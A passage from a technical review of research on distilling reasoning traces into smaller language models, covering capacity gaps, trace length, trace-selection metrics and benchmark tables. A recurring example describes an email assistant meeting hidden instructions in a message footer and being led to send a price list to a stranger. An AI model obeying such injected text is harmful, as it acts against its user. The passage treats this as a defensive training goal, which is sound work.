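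The lead over short traces is 2.5 points on average, and it breaks down like this:

| Test | Test problems | Short only | Mix-Long | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 61.0 | 64.7 | +0.74 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 82.0 | 81.4 | −0.12 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 26.4 | 28.6 | +0.44 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 37.5 | 45.0 | +1.50 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |

The mixed run solved 18 AMC problems instead of 15, and those three problems supply about 1.5 points of the 2.5-point average gain. With only 40 problems, the standard error of a single score near 40% is almost 8 points. Li and colleagues also picked the one-to-four ratio because it gave the highest average on these same five tests, which tends to inflate the result a little. The 3.7-point gain on MATH is harder to dismiss because it amounts to about 185 problems. Something about the mixed run did help on MATH,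 but it may not have been the mixture.

### Comparing students with their untrained selves

Li and colleagues compared students only after training. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran the experiment on six Qwen students with the published data, code and training settings, and also reported each student's score from before training. Most of the trained students scored lower than they had before training.

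This changes how to interpret the table above. When a 1.5B student scores 34.2 after training on short traces and 27.0 after long ones, both may have lowered its score, with the short traces doing less damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the instruct models had already learned to reason well during their original training, and that fine-tuning on a few thousand teacher traces disrupted this ability. They don't establish why. The student may forget things, the teacher's style may not suit it, or the teacher's traces may be worse than the student's original training data.

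Their second objection is that the filter keeps only the problems that both teachers solved. This is a sensible way to isolate the quality of the reasoning, because both students then train on the same problems. But a developer would also keep the problems that only the better teacher can solve, since they are extra examples and often the hard ones. For the email assistant, the equivalent would be to discard every well-hidden injection that a weak teacher fell for and then conclude that the strong teacher has little to offer.

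Kajitsuka and colleagues also object that some students are larger than their teachers, as when a 3B model teaches a 32B one. They leave such pairs out because nobody trying to save money would use them.

An appendix to their paper examines Mix Distillation. During fine-tuning, the program averages the loss over a batch of examples and then adjusts the model's weights once. In the published code, ordinary training used 2 examples per adjustment. Mixed training used batches of 5 and accumulated 4 of them, so 20 examples went into each adjustment. With N training examples and two passes through the data, this gives

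ordinary training: 2N / 2 = N updates

mixed training: 2N / 20 = N / 10 updates

The mixed students had thus updated their weights a tenth as often. To separate the effect of mixing from the effect of fewer updates, Kajitsuka and colleagues retrained a 7B student on each teacher's traces separately, this time also with 20 examples per update. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the student trained only on the large teacher's traces now matched or beat the mixed one. In that setting, most of the apparent benefit of mixing came from making fewer updates.

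They did not rerun the 3B student with long and short traces, so the figure of 45.9 has not been retested. The same difference in batch size is a plausible reason for its lead, particularly since fewer updates meant less damage throughout their runs. The batch size difference cannot explain the long-trace gap, because the students trained only on long traces and those trained only on short traces had the same settings and number of examples.

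### BIG-Bench Hard, task by task

To find cases where training does help, Kajitsuka and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks such as sorting words or following a series of swaps. They gave every model a few worked examples in its prompt and kept the 15 tasks on which the teachers' average score exceeded the students' by more than 30 percentage points. Most tasks have 250 problems, which they split into 150 for training and 100 for testing. Each teacher contributed traces for every training problem it solved correctly.

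The students were Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B. The teachers were Qwen2.5 at 14B and 72B in the comparison of teacher sizes, and again Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B-Preview in the comparison of trace lengths. Kajitsuka and colleagues say a task shows a capacity gap if the less capable teacher produces the better student at the smallest student sizes and this lead shrinks or reverses as the student grows. The table gives the 0.5B student's accuracy in percent, followed by their verdict across all student sizes. "Unreliable" means that at least one student did worse after training than before.

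| Task | 14B / 72B teacher | Short / long traces | Gap by teacher size? | Gap by trace length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date understanding | 50 / 56 | 53 / 67 | No | No |
| Closing brackets (Dyck languages) | 6 / 11 | 12 / 5 | No | No |
| Formal fallacies | 58 / 51 | 51 / 33 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Logical deduction, 3 objects | 52 / 50 | 34 / 50 | Yes | Unreliable |
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 29 / 21 | 25 / 39 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
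| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 19 / 18 | 14 / 22 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Penguins in a table | 46 / 49 | 53 / 44 | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Colored objects | 41 / 34 | 33 / 46 | Yes | No |
| Humorous name changes | 66 / 58 | 60 / 58 | Yes | No |
| Translation errors | 49 / 34 | 33 / 47 | Yes | No |
| Temporal sequences | 78 / 62 | 75 / 67 | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking swaps, 3 objects | 95 / 69 | 95 / 94 | Yes | No |
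| Tracking swaps, 5 objects | 99 / 94 | 87 / 85 | Yes | No |
| Tracking swaps, 7 objects | 39 / 56 | 68 / 57 | No | Yes |
| Word sorting | 18 / 15 | 7 / 17 | Yes | No |

Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that capacity gaps do not consistently dominate. This seems right for trace length, since only two of the ten tasks on which training reliably helped show the pattern. Their conclusion has less support for teacher size, since by their own count eight of eleven tasks show it. Many of the individual differences are small for tests of about 100 problems, so a 3-point lead like the one in word sorting is very weak evidence.

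Averaging their scores over all 15 tasks reduces the noise. The next table gives the results for each student size, first with all the problems each teacher solved and then with only those both teachers solved.

| Student | 72B minus 14B teacher, all data | 72B minus 14B teacher, shared problems | Long minus short, all data | Long minus short, shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −4.4 | −4.3 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
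| 1.5B | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| 3B | +2.2 | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.3 |
| 7B | +1.7 | −0.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

Each average covers close to 1,500 test problems, so differences of about 2 points could easily be chance. The 0.5B student loses more than that when it learns from the 72B teacher, and the loss is the same with and without the filter. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for a 0.5B student in mathematics. A capacity gap between very small students and very large teachers therefore looks real, although it seems to disappear by the time the student reaches 1.5B.

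For the larger students, the filter cancels the strong teacher's advantage. Averaged over the four student sizes, the 72B teacher leads the 14B teacher by about half a point when each contributes all its correct solutions, but trails by more than a point after filtering to the shared problems. The filter removes 12.7% of the 72B teacher's examples and 4.8% of the 14B teacher's. The long-trace teacher leads by about a point with or without the filter.

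The 0.5B student gained from long traces on BIG-Bench Hard, whereas in mathematics small students lost the most from them. A likely reason is that the "long" traces here were not very long. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that on these tasks the answers of students taught by QwQ-32B-Preview averaged between 339 and 449 tokens, compared with 235 to 299 for students taught with short traces. Li and colleagues' 3B student wrote 3,385 tokens after training on long mathematics traces. The BIG-Bench Hard results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about a somewhat wordier teacher but little about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

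A strong teacher helped most clearly on two tasks, closing brackets and sorting words. In the bracket task, the student receives a string of opening brackets and must supply the missing closing ones. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems, and the 14B teacher solved 49. A 1.5B student then reached 49% with the stronger teacher and 14% with the weaker one. On the problems both teachers solved, the average difference between their students shrank from 18.5 points to 3.25. The comparison of trace lengths also reversed on the bracket task, where the short-trace teacher was more accurate and its students did better. The number of correct examples a teacher could supply mattered more than its size or the length of its reasoning.

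Most of these results come from single training runs. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds each, for students up to 3B. For the 1.5B student, the 72B teacher's lead on the bracket task remained large in the repeats, at 49.7% against 13.0%. For the 3B student, each teacher's results varied by about 11 points between seeds, more than the difference between the teachers. To check their more surprising findings, the researchers chose tasks on which training had failed or the capacity gap had been absent. They did not repeat any of the eight tasks that did show a gap by teacher size, so it is unclear how many of those eight gaps would appear again.

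They also concede that the capacity gap exists, and they expect it to matter more when the candidate teachers are about equally good. They acknowledge that their main protocol deliberately lets the amount of data vary along with the quality of the reasoning, that the 30-point threshold has no theoretical basis, and that their evidence for the benefit of training comes from a single benchmark. They did check the conclusion about teacher size with Gemma 2 teachers, and one task in five showed the gap.

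The comparison with the untrained student is probably their most useful contribution. They tested three other tasks that fell just short of the 30-point threshold, and training was unreliable on all of them. On an object-counting task, the 7B student scored 82% before training and 40% after learning from QwQ-32B-Preview. Anyone who compared only the trained students would have missed this drop. A developer who trains an email assistant on corrected trajectories could make the same mistake by comparing two teachers without checking whether the assistant handled calendars better before training.

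### Whether more data closes the gap

A few thousand long traces might be too few for a small student. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the Valley* with nine instruct models from 0.5B to 14B parameters. They trained each model on between 8,000 and 220,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the results with the same models before this training.

With 8,000 traces, students of all sizes lost accuracy and wrote much longer answers. Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen 14B fell from 50% to 45%. More data then helped every student, but not equally:

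- Qwen 14B clearly exceeded its untrained score with 16,000 traces, and reached 66% with 32,000.
- Qwen 1.5B slightly exceeded its untrained score with 32,000.
- Qwen 0.5B was still below its untrained score with 220,000, at 11% against 14%.
- Gemma 3 1B was also still below, at 15% against 24%.

More data therefore reverses the damage for Qwen students of 1.5B parameters and above, but not for the smallest ones. Luo and colleagues did not train the same students on equally many short traces, so their experiment shows when long traces become better than no training, but not when they become better than short traces.

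The training settings also complicate the result. Luo and colleagues used 8 examples per update for the smallest dataset and 128 for the largest, so every run made about 3,000 to 4,000 updates. Extra updates therefore cannot explain the recovery. But the students with little data also had the noisiest updates, because each update used only 8 examples, and this noise may have caused part of their decline.

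*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a 7B student improved more reliably when it trained repeatedly on the same long traces than when it trained on new ones, until it had fully memorized the repeated traces. The result for Mix Distillation therefore doesn't mean that fewer updates are always better. The right number presumably depends on how much the student could lose from more training.

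Luo and colleagues attribute the initial decline to students learning to imitate the style of long reasoning before they learn the skill. They identified reflective answers by searching for phrases such as "double-check" and having another model judge whether the answer reconsidered its steps. The share of the Qwen students' answers that were reflective rose from less than 5% before training to about 75% after 8,000 traces. In the 1.5B and 3B students, reflective answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest.

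Longer answers give a student more chances to go wrong. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and no step corrects another, all the steps are right about 90% of the time in a ten-step answer and 37% of the time in a hundred-step answer. To test this separately from mathematical knowledge, Luo and colleagues wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. After training on 8,000 long traces, Qwen 7B's accuracy fell by 30% while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. The student got worse at sums it could do before, but the experiment does not prove that length caused the errors, because accuracy and length changed together.

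One of their examples shows what went wrong. The correct answer to a long sum is 11,440, and the untrained 3B student finds it. After training on 8,000 long traces, the same student writes that 11,250 plus 50 is 11,290, 10 too low. It says "wait", tries other ways of arranging the sum and rechecks each step, but it makes the same mistake every time, marks the step "Correct" and answers 11,430. After 64,000 traces, the student checks its steps and gets the sum right.

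In this example, the student learned form before judgment, because it could write down a check before it could use the check to find an error. The example also suggests that judgment can follow if the student is large enough and sees enough data.

Reinforcement learning does not reliably undo the early damage. Luo and colleagues further trained Qwen students of 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B by rewarding correct final answers. Students first fine-tuned on 8,000 long traces stayed behind students that had not been fine-tuned on any. Those first fine-tuned on 128,000 traces learned faster and ended well ahead, including the 0.5B student, which had scored below its starting point after supervised fine-tuning. A score taken right after supervised fine-tuning can therefore understate how much a student gained from the traces, at least when it was trained on a great many.

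### When size matters and when the stronger teacher wins

Later work supports a penalty for long traces in small students. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, found short traces better for Qwen students of 1.5B and 3B and long traces marginally better at 7B, much as Li and colleagues had. They also varied the teacher more gradually. They averaged the weights of a 32B instruct model and a 32B reasoning model from the same family:

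teacher weights = λ · instruct weights + (1 − λ) · reasoning weights

The resulting teacher reasons at length when λ is near 0 and concisely when λ is near 1. Two 3B students, one Qwen and one Llama, usually did best with a teacher between these extremes. This gives some independent support to the idea behind Mix Distillation, for which the original scores were weak evidence. Measures of how well a trace fits a particular student are attempts to find that middle more precisely.

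In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) report the opposite for length. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers and had other models shorten them to between 9% and 21% of their original length. They then trained students with 0.8B, 8B, 9B and 20B parameters. The full traces gave the highest accuracy at every size and with both teachers. Even the 0.8B student reached 53.2% with full traces from one teacher, compared with 48.1% and 50.0% with the two shortened versions.

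The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement, since Griot and colleagues had about fifty times as many traces as Li and colleagues. Griot and colleagues also used different questions, many of them multiple-choice items on medicine and general knowledge, for which a full trace may be fairly short. Shortened traces also differ from solutions that a concise teacher writes from scratch, because the model that shortens a trace may cut a step the student needs. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that small students should get short traces. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), a study of what training changes in a student's weights, still cites the finding that small students learn better from short solutions.

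The evidence fits together best if the penalty for length applies only to students of up to about 3B parameters that train on a few thousand traces, each thousands of tokens long, in a subject they don't know well. Changing any of these conditions can shrink the penalty or remove it. The 3B figure comes mostly from models released in 2024, and judging by the mathematics specialist, it would be lower for small models that know more. A corrected email trajectory with a few short remarks is closer in length to the BIG-Bench Hard traces than to QwQ's mathematics solutions, so length may be a minor problem there. It would be a bigger problem for long agent runs with extended reasoning at each step.

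The teacher's size seems to matter less, except for students of about 0.5B, and even for them the effect varies by task. On a test of multistep arithmetic, Kajitsuka and colleagues' 0.5B student rose from 27% to 89% with the 72B teacher but only to 58% with the 14B teacher. On a test of ambiguous pronouns, a 1.5B student rose from 51% to 71% with the 14B teacher but fell to 35% with the 72B teacher. Some of this variation is surely noise from single runs. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the smallest students struggle to come anywhere near their teacher's performance, which would limit how much the choice of training data can affect them.

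A much stronger teacher is still the better choice when the weaker one fails on many of the problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest, as a rough guide from two tasks, that the stronger teacher's advantage becomes decisive once it supplies about 1.3 times as many correct examples. If one candidate teacher for the email assistant follows half of the hidden instructions and another resists nearly all of them, the second can supply about twice as many correct runs, including runs on the difficult cases. A developer should probably choose it even for a small student. If both teachers resist nearly all of the attacks, the cheaper or more concise one may do just as well, provided that the assistant it trains also does better than the untrained one.

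## Studies of which traces suit which student

Two or three teachers are too few to show whether any simple property of a teacher predicts how well its students will do. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared eleven teachers and looked for a measure that a developer could compute before training.

### Eleven teachers and five students

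The teachers were reasoning models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each wrote three sets of solutions to the same 5,000 mathematics problems, giving 33 datasets. The five students were base models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained each student on each dataset, for a total of 165 runs, and averaged the three runs for each teacher-student pair. A student's score is its mean accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

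These are the results for the smallest student, Qwen2.5-3B, with the best teacher first. The last two columns contain measures explained below.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's own score | Student's score | Mean surprisal | Rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 0.70 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4B | 87.3 | 33.3 | 0.82 | 2.99 |
| QwQ-32B | 32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 0.89 | 2.86 |
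| Nemotron-Super | 49B | 82.3 | 33.0 | 0.66 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 30B | 92.3 | 31.2 | 0.85 | 3.01 |
| Magistral-Small | 24B | 71.0 | 30.6 | 0.61 | 3.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | 91.1 | 29.6 | 0.90 | 3.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 235B | 91.2 | 26.4 | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | 83.4 | 24.4 | 1.45 | 4.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 88.3 | 22.9 | 1.35 | 3.94 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14B | 72.7 | 18.2 | 1.21 | 3.62 |

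Yang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how well a teacher's size and its own score predicted its students' scores. This correlation compares two rankings and equals 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Averaged over the five students, it was 0.01 for the teacher's size and 0.23 for the teacher's own score. The teacher's score somewhat predicted the 14B student's scores (0.49), but barely predicted the 3B student's (0.03).

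The study gives no scores for the untrained students, so its data don't show whether the worst teachers helped a little or did harm. The missing scores don't affect the rankings, because subtracting a student's starting score from all of its results would leave their order unchanged.

Some differences between teachers depend on the student. DeepSeek-R1 was the third-best teacher for the 14B student but the seventh-best for the 3B one, while Qwen3-8B was the fifth-best for the 14B student and the best for the 3B one. This looks like the learnability gap. But much of what makes a set of traces good or bad seems to be the same for every student. The rankings for these two students still correlate at about 0.69, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was the worst teacher for all five students.

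The results are also evidence against giving small students the shortest traces. The two GPT-OSS models and Phi-4 wrote about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens per problem, while the other eight teachers wrote at least 8,800. For four of the five students, including the smallest, these three teachers ranked last. Their traces were also unfamiliar in style, so brevity may not be the cause. In earlier experiments, the small students that lost accuracy on long traces were mostly instruct models, which already had a skill to lose. The students here were base models that went through the data eight to ten times.

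### Why familiar traces are not enough

If unfamiliar traces are bad for students, a developer might choose the traces to which the student assigns the highest probability. The usual measure of unfamiliarity is surprisal, the −log p that supervised fine-tuning sums in its loss.

A trace the student would have written anyway teaches it little, because most of the training signal comes from tokens to which the student gave low probability. The traces most likely under the Qwen2.5-7B student came from Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super, with mean surprisals of 0.55 and 0.60, and the student scored 47.6 and 48.3 after training on them. It scored 52.0 after training on QwQ-32B's traces, which had a mean surprisal of 0.82. Too much surprisal was worse than too little. The student scored 42.7 after training on GPT-OSS-20B's traces, which had a mean surprisal of 1.36.

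Yang and colleagues therefore look for traces that are unlikely in absolute terms but plausible next to the alternatives. A token's rank is its place in the student's ordering of all possible next tokens, with 1 for the likeliest. A token with probability 0.1 may still be the student's second choice. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

with both sums over all the tokens of the trace. Lower is better. The cap of 100 stops a few very strange tokens from dominating the result.

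Here is the calculation for three four-token snippets. The first two are made up, and the third uses the values Qwen2.5-7B assigned to a phrase from GPT-OSS-20B.

| Snippet | Ranks | Surprisals | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the student would write anyway | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.11, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11 | 4 / 0.42 = 9.5 |
| Unusual but plausible | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 0.11, 0.11, 2.30, 2.30 | 7 / 4.82 = 1.5 |
| "Check no extra trick" | 153, 504, 18, 1414 | 7.28, 9.62, 4.91, 10.69 | 318 / 32.5 = 9.8 |

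The first and third snippets get similarly poor values, the first because it has almost no surprisal to divide by, and the third because it has very high ranks, three of which the cap reduces to 100.

### How well the ratio predicts results

Across the five students, the ratio's correlation with scores after training averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. Computing the ratio takes only one pass of each trace through the untrained student, and 200 traces per teacher gave as good a correlation as 5,000.

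Part of this success comes from the three teachers whose traces were bad for almost every student. Without them, the average correlation, recalculated from the published scores, is about 0.73 for the ratio and about −0.15 for surprisal. The negative figure means that more familiar traces did slightly worse. These figures are rough because only eight teachers remain, but they suggest that surprisal mostly identifies very unfamiliar traces, while the ratio also helps distinguish among the rest.

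There is less evidence that the ratio matches traces to particular students. QwQ-32B has the lowest ratio for all five students. When Yang and colleagues computed the ratio with the 14B model and used it for every student, the correlation fell only from 0.86 to 0.79. The 0.86 is also somewhat generous, since it depends on the cap. With the same teacher-student pairs, a cap of 50 gives 0.70 and a cap of 500 gives 0.82.

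Yang and colleagues then used the ratio to choose one trace per problem from the 33 available. These are the students' scores after training, averaged over all five:

| Training data | Traces | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5,000 | 44.0 |
| Lowest surprisal | 5,000 | 45.1 |
| Highest quality according to another model | 5,000 | 48.5 |
| QwQ-32B only | 5,000 | 50.1 |
| Lowest rank-surprisal ratio | 5,000 | 51.3 |
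| One trace from every teacher | 55,000 | 52.5 |

Choosing traces by the ratio beats random choice by more than 7 points, but using QwQ-32B as the teacher for every trace gains about 6 of those points. A developer who can identify one good teacher therefore gets most of the benefit without choosing trace by trace. The full set of 55,000 traces scores highest only because of Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 41.5 with all the data and 28.5 with the selected traces. That student apparently benefited more from additional data than from better-fitting examples.

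Discarding traces with wrong answers before choosing did not help, and the average fell slightly to 50.7. A failed mathematics solution can still contain a lot of sound reasoning. This result probably doesn't carry over to safety, because a trajectory that ends with the agent sending the price list to a stranger demonstrates the act the training is meant to prevent.

The ratio also counts all tokens alike, so it doesn't separate form from judgment. A corrected email trajectory could get a good value because its warnings use fresh but plausible wording, even if the student would have made the right tool call without any training. The training data here were all mathematics, and nobody has shown that the ratio predicts anything about safe behavior.

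### Disagreement between teacher and student

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) examines, token by token, which parts of a teacher's guidance would move the student toward right answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward the teacher's. The study measured whether the teacher's guidance pointed in a useful direction, but did not train any models.

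To do this, Armandpour and colleagues sampled 200 answers to a question from the student and arranged them as a tree that branches wherever two answers diverge. They sampled further continuations from the branches to estimate how often each next token led to a correct final answer. If P is the student's probability for a token, S the chance of success after it, and S̄ the student's average chance of success at that point, the ideal push on the token is

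P · (S − S̄)

They then computed the cosine between this ideal push and the teacher's actual push over the possible next tokens. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

The students were Qwen3 models with 0.6B and 1.7B parameters. The teachers were either larger models or the student itself with a worked solution in its context. The teacher's guidance was better on answers that ended up wrong:

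| Student and test | Cosine on correct answers | Cosine on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1.7B, reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| 0.6B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| 1.7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.012 | 0.028 |

Chance could explain the last difference, but not the other three. When the student is already succeeding, the teacher has little to correct. But all these averages are tiny, and the values for single tokens span almost the whole range from −1 to 1.

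Guidance was also slightly better where the teacher and the student disagreed more, as one would expect if the student learns little from familiar text, but the correlation was below 0.05. Many disagreements are about style, such as whether to write "four" or "4", and a developer needs the outcomes as well as the probabilities to pick out the useful ones.

The factor P in the formula is another reason to prefer tokens that the student already gives a reasonable probability. Suppose a token always leads to success and the average chance of success is one half. If the student gives the token a probability of 0.3, the ideal push is 0.15, but at a probability of 0.01 it is only 0.005. The teacher's push contains the same factor, so a single update can strengthen a token that is already fairly likely but can hardly introduce a new one. Supervised fine-tuning does not scale down its push on unlikely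 tokens in this way, so it can teach new behavior, but this may also be how it damages a small student's existing skills.

### Prefix recovery

Surprisal and rank describe how a student reacts to a finished text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead test whether the student can do anything with it. Their measure, prefix recovery, works as follows:

1. Take a trace whose final answer a program has verified.
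2. Show the untrained student the first 25% of it.
3. Let the student finish the solution four times, and count the correct answers.
4. Do the same with the first 50% and the first 75%.
5. Divide the number of correct answers by 12.

If the student succeeds once after a quarter of the trace, twice after half and four times after three quarters, its recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

Likelihood can't supply this information because the student never has to act on its own. Each token's probability is computed from the teacher's preceding words, so a mistake by the student doesn't affect what follows. A trace may have a high average likelihood and still contain one decisive step that the student would never find. It may also have a low likelihood only because of its wording, even though the student could easily finish the argument in its own words. The three cuts also show roughly where the difficulty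 lies, since a student that fails after 25% of the trace and succeeds after 75% needed something in between.

Li, Guo and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 traces and three Qwen3 students. They classed half the traces as "fragile" and half as "robust", based on how likely the smallest student was to succeed. The two halves were similar in length.

| Student | All traces | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
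| 0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

For the smallest student, the difference between robust and fragile traces was 66 percentage points after a quarter of the solution, 49 after half and 23 after three quarters. Larger students could continue most of the traces that the smallest could not. A correct solution that one student can use can therefore be nearly useless to another.

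The measure does not include a cut at 0%, so it doesn't show whether the student could have solved the problem without the trace. A student that could will show high recovery whether or not the trace helped. A simple model based on the student's initial chance of success and the length of the trace explained 60% of the variation in recovery. High recovery also isn't a reason to train on a trace, because a student that can always finish the solution may have little to learn from it.

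The paper uses recovery to predict when a student gains from matching the teacher's full probabilities instead of only the recorded tokens, but it does not train students on traces chosen by recovery. On fragile traces, matching the probabilities beat ordinary fine-tuning by 15.8 points on one mathematics test, compared with 8.8 points on more stable traces. Compared with the untrained student, matching the probabilities raised OlympiadBench scores by 4.3 points at 0.6B and 2.6 at 1.7B, made no difference at 4B, and lowered them by 1.0 point at 8B.

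Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the disappearing gain to the larger students' greater capacity, but the training method also changed at the size where the gain disappeared. They trained all the weights of the two smaller students, but for the 4B and 8B students they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Either difference could explain the result.

Prefix recovery would be easy to adapt to the email assistant if the developer chooses the cuts carefully. If the prefix includes the remark that the footer did not come from the user, the student only has to follow a conclusion the teacher has already reached. A cut just after the assistant opens the message would test whether the student can reach that conclusion itself, as long as the test also includes runs where the user does want the file sent.

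### Traces from a mid-sized assistant

Developers can also make traces that fit the student. *MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places a "teacher assistant" between a strong teacher and a small student. The assistant's size and the length of its reasoning both fall between those of the other two models.

The strong teacher, a 32B reasoning model, writes long solutions to 12,000 math problems. Ding and colleagues discard the wrong and overlong ones and fine-tune a 14B instruct model on the rest. They then merge the 14B model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which roughly halves the length of its answers. The merged model is the assistant, and the students train on its solutions.

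The scores below are averages over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench, MATH-500 and GSM8K. For the last column, Ding and colleagues themselves ran a version of Mix Distillation, which blends long and short traces.

| Student | Untrained | Strong teacher | Assistant before merging | Merged assistant (MiCoTA) | Mix-Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 40.5 | 44.9 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 43.3 | 41.7 |
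| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 32.5 |

Plain distillation from the strong teacher made all three students worse than before training. MiCoTA beat it by 9 to 12 points, even though the merged assistant scored only 56.4 and the strong teacher scored 72.8. The teacher's size alone does not explain the gain, because before merging, the same 14B model was hardly better than the strong teacher for the 3B student.

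The gains of 2.8 to 3.9 points over the untrained students are much less certain. The 7B student gained 3.5 points, 3.2 of them from solving five more AMC problems and one more AIME problem, while its accuracy on the 500 MATH problems fell from 72.6% to 70.4%. The 3B student's MATH accuracy also fell slightly. The evidence for a real improvement is strongest for the 1.5B student, which solved 29 more of the 500 MATH problems. MiCoTA's lead over Mix-Long depends on similarly few problems.

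So MiCoTA clearly prevents harm, but it is unclear whether it teaches the 3B and 7B students much. Its traces are both shorter than the strong teacher's and more familiar to the students. Ding and colleagues measured how improbable the text was under each student model, per character, and for the 3B student the figure fell from 0.26 with the strong teacher's traces to 0.13 with the merged assistant's. Instruct models that already reason well may keep their skills when trained on such traces because the training changes them so little. This would also explain why Yang and colleagues found that the most familiar traces are not the best, since their base models had less skill to lose and needed traces with something new in them.

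### Easy solutions first, and a teacher that is too brief

A trace can suit a student at one stage of training but not at another. In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe that a reasoning model can often solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning at length. They argue that small students struggle with long solutions, which are too complex, and gain little from brief ones, which are too compact.

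Jiang and colleagues train the student in two stages, first to solve problems internally and then to write out what it can already do as explicit reasoning. They report that this clearly outperforms single-stage training on difficult mathematics tests. This is good evidence that the order helps, although single-stage distillation is a weak baseline, as MiCoTA's results show.

Making the teacher more concise can also backfire. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B student with two versions of the same 8B teacher, one of which had been trained with an extra penalty for long answers. The two teachers were equally accurate, but the penalized one wrote answers about 14% shorter.

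| | Standard teacher | Concise teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mean accuracy on ten tests | 58.98 | 58.92 |
| Teacher's mean answer length in tokens | 5,036 | 4,356 |
| Student's mean accuracy after training | 58.96 | 56.88 |

The student started at 46.33 and improved a lot with either teacher. But it did worse with the concise teacher than with the other on nine of the ten tests. Its overall score with the concise teacher was also below the 57.40 it reached through reinforcement learning without a teacher.

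This student trained on its own answers, not the teacher's short ones. It received a reward for correct answers, and the teacher's probabilities determined how much of the credit went to each token. A concise teacher may give low probabilities to intermediate steps that a 4B model needs but an 8B model can skip. Wang and colleagues offer this explanation but do not test it. They also report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of the 2-point difference is noise.

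The results could differ for supervised fine-tuning on short traces and for terse trajectories from tool-using agents. Still, the teacher's accuracy did not show that its guidance had become less useful.

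## Altered traces and model internals: what a student copies

In 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported near parity with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with students of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Training also brought the students much closer to ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, a student did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training. But the 13B student's score on factual questions fell from 20 to 15, and it rose to 27 only when the training data consisted of similar factual questions. The students also became less toxic, so copying the style had some value for safety. Later work trained students on the teacher's written reasoning steps, usually for problems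 with checkable answers, and produced much larger gains in ability. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a 32B student trained on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 solved 17 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, up from 5 before training. Style alone can't explain that gain, so researchers began altering traces to find out which parts matter.

### Wrong answers, random digits and shuffled steps

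For these experiments, Li, Cao and colleagues used 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They altered the traces in several ways, trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, and compared the results. The average in the last column also includes two much smaller benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Training traces | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of four tests |
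|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 84.8 | 47.6 | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 89.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
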